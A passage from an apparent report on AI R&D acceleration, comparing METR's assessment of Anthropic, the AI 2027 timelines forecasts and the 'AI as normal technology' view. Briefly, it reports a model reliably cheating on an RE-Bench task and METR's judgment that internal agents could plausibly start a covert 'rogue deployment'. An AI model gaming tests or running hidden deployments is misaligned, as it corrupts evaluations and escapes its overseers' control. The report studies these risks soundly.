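A change in the pace of progress is better evidence than the share of tasks. One capability threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once AI doubles the rate of progress. In a document published in August 2026, the company estimated that AI had sped up its work considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a value above two plausible.

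METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data before concluding that the pace had doubled. It also judged that the public August document had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was unsure.

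The estimate of a twofold acceleration is sensitive to the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the trend includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

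Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses, shows why the two figures are hard to reconcile:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D computing power)^0.45

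With computing power fixed, 12 times the labour would give 3.9 times the progress, which is above the top of METR's range. Doubling progress would take only 3.5 times the labour.

METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this extra computing power separately brings AI's share below half. His argument matters here because slow adoption could reduce the money available for experiments.

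### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

A doubling of pace could be a one-off gain or the start of a longer acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their baseline model this happens when

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train an AI model to a given level. A 1% rise in efficiency changes the rate of further algorithmic improvement by a% directly and raises AI capabilities by c%. A 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of improvement by b%. In most industries a is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution, b × c, has to make up the difference.

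This condition has no term for the use of AI by outside firms. Overstated benchmarks do affect it, through b, because a model that scores higher without becoming a better researcher does little to speed up the next round of improvements.

The authors estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on how much faster engineers say they work with AI, the gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point compounds to a 3.3-fold rise in research productivity, and a 15% gain would compound to a sevenfold rise. The loop seems too weak to sustain itself, but the authors see evidence that the gain per point has been increasing.

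Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The 9% and 15% figures imply that it needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger, but neither estimate is precise. Two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The 9% depends on engineers' reports, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size and for the framing and coarseness of its questions. If engineers overrate the help they get, the true return is below 9% and the loop is weaker.

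*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the strength of the feedback against the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, a developer can enter the self-amplifying regime before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. METR's finding of a doubled pace therefore doesn't settle whether progress is self-amplifying.

### How slow adoption can still delay research

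The condition above holds computing power fixed, but AI companies have to pay for it. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let economic output finance more computing power and data. If customers adopt AI slowly, AI companies earn less and can run fewer experiments, which slows research.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If weak sales halved the computing power available for R&D, software progress would run at 0.5^0.45, or 73%, of its former speed, and a milestone 24 months away would take 33 months. If horizons double every four months, a fivefold overstatement of ability would cause about the same nine-month delay. The true delay from weak sales would probably be longer, because the formula leaves out the computing power for training the final models, which would also shrink.

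There was little sign of such a shortage in 2026. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. The world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. So revenue has recently grown faster than computing power. Firms evidently pay for AI tools well before the tools change what the firms produce.

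Investors also pay for computing power before customers do. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing a stock offering that could be the largest ever. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

Slow adoption could matter more later through its effect on revenue. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes Alex Imas and Luis Garicano's finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. If that continues, AI companies will need their revenue to keep rising quickly, and investors who paid in advance may lose patience if it doesn't. Todd points out that the recent speed-up in revenue growth partly reflects Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. Nobody knows whether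 Anthropic can sustain that rate.

Slow adoption could also deprive developers of data. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI systems need practice to become good at most tasks and that AI companies lack the data for it. Developers can generate their own training problems in mathematics and programming because the answers are easy to check, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. They can't easily do the same for running a hospital ward. A lack of users would therefore delay broad ability more than it would delay the automation of AI research.

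### From a capability date to a risk forecast

A forecast of harm needs more than the date when a dangerous capability arrives. It also depends on how well developers and society have prepared by then:

chance of harm by a date = chance that the capability exists by then × chance of harm if it exists, given the preparations

Amodei (2026) argues for the second factor in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards, and that whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it.

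Suppose that benchmarks point to a dangerous capability in mid-2027 and that the safeguards against it will be ready at the end of that year, leaving the world exposed for six months. If the scores are ten times too high, the capability arrives about 13 months later and the safeguards are ready first, as long as nobody slows down work on them because the danger seems further off. If the scores are right but adoption is slow, the capability still arrives in mid-2027, but the safeguards may come later, because hospitals, banks and power companies also take time to adopt AI for defence. A six-month delay would double the exposure to a year.

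Slow adoption by customers does little to reduce the risk of loss of control, because much of the preparation for it has to happen inside the AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" of agents running without human knowledge. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) judged misaligned models less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through the company's own use.

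According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research. That plan only works if Anthropic recognises when it reaches this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

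Forecasters can agree about capabilities and still disagree about harm. In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed for two years before 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. But for every extreme event in the survey, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median was still above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Even assuming a tenfold acceleration did not close this gap. The superforecasters expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the harm.

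## How does AI 2027 account for the gap?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading AI company early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The scenario rests on a timeline forecast that expresses the gap between benchmarks and real work as a number of months.

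Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made that forecast in *Timelines Forecast*, which also includes separate estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Both groups estimated when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI agent that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers using 5% of its computing power. This milestone is stricter than the automated coder, but neither includes choosing which experiments to run.

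### Method 1: extend the time horizon

The simpler method starts with the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, and a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9). For the horizon a superhuman coder would need, Lifland chose 10 years of work and Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Both added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the ones they release.

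Lifland's 10-year threshold allows for benchmark overstatement. He thought a six-month horizon would be enough if the tasks were real work and the best people set the human times. He raised it to 10 years because METR's tasks are cleaner and its testers less expert. In effect, he assumes the scores will be about 20 times too high when the milestone arrives.

How much this allowance delays the forecast depends on whether the trend's doubling time changes. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to one that shrinks by 10% with every doubling, and 10% to one that grows. The table shows how long the trend would take, starting in March 2025, to reach the horizon each forecaster requires, calculated from their central estimates before the other adjustments.

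| | Lifland (10 years) | Jurkovic (1.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 16.3 | 10.0 |
| Constant doubling time | 73 months (spring 2031) | 45 months (end of 2028) |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 37 months (spring 2028) | 29 months (summer 2027) |

Lifland's 20-fold allowance adds 19 months if the doubling time is constant and only 5 if it shrinks.

Lifland's median from this method was nevertheless August 2027, earlier than either of his dates in the table. Much of the difference comes from also assuming that AI speeds up AI research on the way to the milestone. He expected a superhuman coder to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and the simulation raised the speed gradually towards that figure. The forecast adds a generous amount of time for the gap, but this speedup offsets most of it.

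### Method 2: pass a benchmark, then close the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps", because it models the missing skills one by one. The method starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks in which an agent tries to improve a score, for example by making a training script run better. Human experts scored a median of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best.

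The forecasters used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They counted the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, which they took to be the level of the best human with eight hours per task. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached that level in 2026.

AI 2027 predicts that an AI at this level could not replace an engineer and would need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks. It also predicts that such an AI would raise researchers' productivity by perhaps 50%, but speed up algorithmic progress by only 15% because experiments also need computing power. The rest of the method estimates how long AI would take to get from there to a superhuman coder. The table gives each median in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

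| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long coding projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
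| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The intervals around these medians are very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon gap runs from 2 to 144 months. The sums of the medians also understate the median total, because the distributions are skewed. But the calendar time is much shorter than these sums, because the simulation speeds up progress as the gaps close.

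The feedback gap is the closest to what this report calls benchmark overstatement, because most benchmarks have automatic checks, which most real work lacks. The forecasters also disagree most about this gap. Lifland first estimated that agents' performance on RE-Bench drops by the equivalent of 1 to 18 months of progress when they can't make several attempts and keep the best. He guessed that removing this help covers 5% to 50% of the distance to work that is really hard to check, so he multiplied by 2 to 10, though 5% implies a multiplier of 20. Then he cut the result by half or more, because an AI that had closed the earlier gaps would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. His final range was 0.8 to 45 months.

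Jurkovic looked at METR's data, which separates messier tasks from cleaner ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks in February 2025 was no higher than the best on clean tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. These lags are better evidence than a guess about multipliers, but Jurkovic still chose a median estimate of three months, partly because he expected an AI with month-long horizons to have closed about half the gap. FutureSearch pointed out that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, against 3.4 times for human experts. Because the agents rely so heavily on the score, they could lose more than the experts would on tasks without one.

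With the speedup included, this method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After adjusting for factors outside the models, they arrived at 2030, 2028 and 2033. Diffusion lag barely affects these dates because the milestone is a system inside one AI company.

### Will the list of gaps keep growing?

Critics of the method object that people are bad at judging what a job requires, so they find new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. For example, people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. One of the forecast's authors accepted the point but replied that earlier benchmarks fell much more obviously short of what superhuman coding requires.

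The "other" row is meant to cover such surprises. It makes up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's, which is small judging by the record of past lists. Lifland also set his overall forecast at 2030, later than his models' median of December 2028, because he expected unknown limitations. In August 2026 he wrote that the later date looked more right.

By then the forecasters had themselves identified at least one possible new gap. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecasting work, suggested that "epistemics and alignment" (whether an AI reasons soundly and whether it does what its developers want) might hold back the automated coder. If those improve more slowly than technical skill, he wrote, the trend in AI's usefulness for coding could slow. The 2025 list includes neither. Some critics also thought the list should have included the ability to come up with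 new ideas. The milestone doesn't require that ability, but leaving it out affects forecasts of what happens after coding is automated.

### The dispute over the curves

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) conceded several mistakes, defended the most important assumption and reported paying titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

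The assumption was that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. On this curve, all future doublings together take 45 months, so every horizon, however long, is reached by the end of 2028. The starting horizon doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity, and the date would be the same for 15 nanoseconds as for 15 minutes.

The authors answered that doublings get easier because the AI has become more capable, not because time has passed. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the current doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. This is a fair reply, and it means that a forecaster who believes in this kind of acceleration can't use it to dismiss benchmark overstatement. Suppose the true horizon in March 2025 was 1.5 minutes, not 15. Lowering the start and changing nothing else delays Lifland's milestone by two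 or three months. Under the authors' rule, the delay is about 19 months, because the 3.3 extra doublings come before the others and each takes longer than 4.5 months.

AI 2027 gives two reasons for expecting the doubling time to shrink. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if developers ever build one, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI needs to learn less to go from four-month projects to eight-month ones than to go from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones. Neither argument shows when the faster growth starts. Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied. His estimates suggested mild acceleration between hours and weeks (each doubling 7% easier)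 and strong acceleration between weeks and years (30% easier).

The authors came to think that they should have given this kind of growth a probability above 45%. They also agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the existing data and lead to very different dates.

The RE-Bench forecast also depended on an assumed ceiling, because you can't tell from a set of scores where an S-shaped curve will level off until progress has begun to slow. The forecasters chose about 2.0 and noted that moving it by 0.25 shifts the saturation date by only half a year. But even the lower ceiling, 1.75, is above 1.5, the score that counts as saturation. With a ceiling below 1.5, AI would never saturate the benchmark. The fitted saturation date, 2026, also had little influence on the result. Lifland's simulation used a range from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasters accepted that they had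 joined the RE-Bench and time horizon parts badly.

The clearest error was in the code that modeled how much AI speeds up research. It drew a smooth line, on a logarithmic scale, from a speedup of about 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 at the milestone. The line falls below 1 if extended slightly further back, which would mean that AI had recently been slowing research down. It also reaches a speedup of about 3 at the halfway point, which is probably too high that early. Fixing this bug moved the median by nine months.

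Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025. The largest change was a better model of diminishing returns to research effort, which pushed back the forecast from the time horizon method by 13 months and the one from benchmarks and gaps by 8. Together with the bug fix, the changes moved his median for the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

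titotal's wider point was that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence behind it. The authors replied that people have to decide anyway, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. That seems right as far as it goes, but two years is a large correction for a forecast whose main date was two years away.

### Why the authors moved to uplift

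The group's newer model, which forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, still had to convert a time horizon into that milestone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) shows how much this conversion depends on judgement. Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by six months. He had also shortened that doubling time from 5.5 months, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 months to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

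In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the time horizon method as serviceable but hugely weak. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. The update therefore added two other starting points, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It gave uplift the most weight.

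Their simplest version assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

months to milestone = D × log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_0 − 1))

Here D is the doubling time of the gain, U_0 is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo's medians were 5 months, 2x and 20x. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The next table changes only the starting uplift.

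| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Months to 20x | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study of developers | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | High end of the same study | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.7x | Private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt for all AI R&D labour | 24 | Summer 2028 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

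If the clock for Anthropic's figure starts when the company published it, the last date becomes spring 2027.

The choice of U_AC affects the date less than the choice of required time horizon does. The full model implies 32x in the median case, which adds under four months to Kokotajlo's 21 months. Going from 10x to 40x adds only about 11 months. In the time horizon method, going from Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months to Lifland's of 10 years adds more than two years at a four-month doubling time. The forecasters prefer uplift mainly for this reason. They also think its growth is closer to exponential, so the dispute over curve shapes has less effect on the date.

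Unlike with the 2025 methods, a forecaster who starts from uplift doesn't need to guess how inflated benchmark scores are, because uplift is a measure of usefulness. Uplift is also hardly affected by diffusion lag, because it applies to engineers who already use AI at the companies that build it. The difficulty is now in measuring uplift.

### How well does anyone know the uplift?

METR has measured most directly how much AI speeds up developers. In a randomised trial with AI tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The formula can't produce a date from that result, because an uplift below 1 means there is no gain to double. A later study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them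 work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a much larger uplift. The survey for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, gave a median of 1.25x. Another gave a median of 2x by the start of 2026, and the survey for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, gave a geometric mean of 4x. The gain above 1x therefore rose 12-fold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo used five months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought progress was slower.

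The authors expect that Anthropic's employees overrate the help they get, but argue that this doesn't affect the estimated growth rate unless the bias is also growing. If staff always report three times the true gain, the level is wrong but the doubling time is right, and the forecast is eight months too early. However, the September figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the April figure was a geometric mean, so some of the 12-fold rise may come from the change in survey method. METR's criticisms of the company's survey questions also apply here.

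The participants and the tools differ too. Anthropic's staff write code for AI research with models that aren't public yet, while METR's developers worked on open-source projects with public ones. Both results could be right for the people they describe. Even so, the formula's forecast depends heavily on which one is used. In informal polls in METR's autumn investigation, Anthropic staff claimed a 12-fold gain in productivity. If that is taken as coding uplift, the formula would put the automated coder about four months away, less than a year after the first survey that showed a 4x uplift.

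A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection: uplift measures how much AI speeds people up, while an automated coder has to work without people. If AI did 95% of coding work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, uplift would be 20x. But if that 5% were essential, a company that dismissed its engineers would ship nothing. The simple formula assumes that AI can do this last part too by the time uplift reaches 20x. The full model tries to estimate when AI will be able to do it, by modeling how coding tasks are distributed by difficulty and finding the level of ability at which AI can do all of them. It fits that distribution to today's uplift and how fast uplift is doubling, so its estimate for the hardest tasks is still extrapolated from easier ones.

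### Revenue as an anchor

The revenue method fits an exponential curve to the leading AI developer's annual revenue against its ECI score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the score currently rises by about 15 points a year. Because revenue growth is expected to slow soon, the method uses a median growth rate of five to seven times a year. It then relies on a guess at how much revenue the developer would have when an automated coder arrives.

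Revenue is easy to measure and, unlike a benchmark score, shows that somebody finds the product worth paying for. But it rises both when models gain new abilities and when more customers start using the abilities models already have. If firms take two years to adopt a tool that already works, revenue rises through those two years even if the models don't improve, and the curve counts the rise as progress towards automation. The authors list other causes of revenue growth that their curve ignores, such as the share of computing power that a company devotes to serving customers. They give revenue less weight than uplift because it is harder to say what revenue would correspond to an automated coder.

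All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and all three use the same model of how fast AI ability grows. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and reduced its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

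### Grading the scenario against reality

AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has compared the scenario's dated numbers with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. It puts the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so AI Futures Project preferred to average by category.

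Some benchmark results fell further behind AI 2027's predictions than some real-world measures did. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Because the benchmark has faulty tasks, that shortfall may be weak evidence about ability. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the 2025 model that reaches the milestone on the scenario's schedule. Compared with the originally published graph, which contained an error, it grew at 0.66 times the predicted pace. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.

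Uplift in AI research was also behind schedule, mostly because METR's trial and other evidence led the authors to lower their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for April, when the scenario starts.

The effect of such an error on later forecasts depends on whether the pace or only the starting level was wrong. The grading treats a shortfall as a slower pace, so each later event slips by more than the one before. If only the starting level was wrong, uplift will stay about eight or nine months behind, which would move the scenario's automated coder from the start of 2027 to that autumn. The authors concede that pace is a less natural measure for uplift than for the other predictions.

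In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of this increase came from changing which predictions it graded. The group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also began to grade the uplift from public and internal models separately. Uplift was still well behind the other measures of AI progress, for the same reason as before. The group's largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, as the survey it had chosen showed no movement. The scenario was also wrong that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026; the group saw no sign of that.

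They convert the pace into a date by stretching the time between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and its automated coder at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, 1.75 years become 2.3, and the automated coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028.

### What the dates leave out

Until August 2026, the authors hadn't settled whether they were forecasting what would happen or what could happen. Their published notes implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but some of the authors had assumed they didn't. Since then, all their dates have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects regulation, or expects companies to hold back their own models, has to add that delay separately. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to test, because a late milestone might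 mean that the model was wrong or that somebody slowed progress down.

The same condition applies to the group's November update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their forecast dates much earlier in response to METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. They concluded that the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the conclusion.

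In three months, AI's contribution to research went from behind the scenario to ahead of it, largely because of one estimate with a wide interval. The comparison depends on where in that interval the true value lies. As a rough calculation, if AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, it speeds up overall progress by about 1.7 times. If software is half of all progress, as the 2025 forecast assumed, AI must be speeding up software research by about 2.4 times, which would be ahead of the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026. At the bottom of METR's range, where progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same steps give about 1.5 for software, which would still be behind the scenario.

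Others who followed the evidence closely were less sure. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi was not surprised by METR's result. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

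## Why do "normal technology" forecasts expect slower effects?

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known argument for much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They restated the argument that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that the effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, because there are many steps between building a better model and changing the economy.

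### Four stages, each with a speed limit

The "normal technology" framework adapts an older theory of how innovations spread. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. The framework splits diffusion into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and norms change around it. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*.

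| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The "last mile" of making a product work for its users; reliability lagging behind capability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
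| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Forecasts that extend the trend in time horizons start from the first row. The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts start from coding uplift and use the second row. Narayanan and Kapoor think the last two rows will take longest.

Their evidence for slow early adoption is that many people have access to AI but use it little. About 40% of American adults used generative AI when Narayanan compiled his slides, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a gain of about 25% for each hour spent with AI, so the total is small mainly because people use AI for so little of their work. The pattern is similar in medicine. A survey by the American Medical Association found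 that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024, according to the guide.

Radiology is their example of slow adaptation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified an ability at which radiologists outperform AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. But radiologists may have such an ability that no one has identified. Radiology would then be an example of the mixed case, where firms are right to hold back.

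### Why benchmarks measure only the first stage

Narayanan and Kapoor accept benchmarks as a measure of progress in methods, but object to reading them as a measure of progress in applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, the American test for new lawyers. They argue that this shows very little about its ability to practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills that are hard to measure in a standardised test. This problem is called poor construct validity, meaning that a test doesn't measure what its users take it to measure.

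More realistic tasks don't fully solve this problem. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers a wide range of real job tasks, and building it took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. Epoch AI praised the care that went into it but still called using benchmarks to predict job automation "fundamentally flawed". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, adds that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles complex professional work. If so, benchmarks overstate usefulness more in some occupations than in others, and probably by relatively little in programming, where a computer can check much of the work. METR's sevenfold estimate, which comes from code review, would then be too small a correction for law or management.

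### How slow use can delay ability

In the normal-technology argument, people are slow to use AI capabilities after they arrive, and slow use also delays their arrival. Narayanan says that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. To find out how their systems fail, developers need people to use them, but people won't use them widely until they fail less. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

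Suppose an ability takes four rounds of deployment, each with three months of training and then 21 months in which people adopt the system and its developers learn from the results. The ability arrives after eight years. Making the training ten times faster saves less than 11 months, because deployment takes most of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about AI that improves itself because they think the main limits are outside the system, where a better technical design can't remove them.

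On this view, both explanations of the gap are right. Benchmark scores overstate what products can do, and people and institutions are slow to use even what works. Slow use also keeps the products unreliable. A forecaster who corrects only for the overstated scores would still predict effects too early.

### Is reliability improving?

Narayanan and Kapoor's group has tried to measure the gap between capability and reliability, which in 2025 was largely an assertion. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests to an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only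 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

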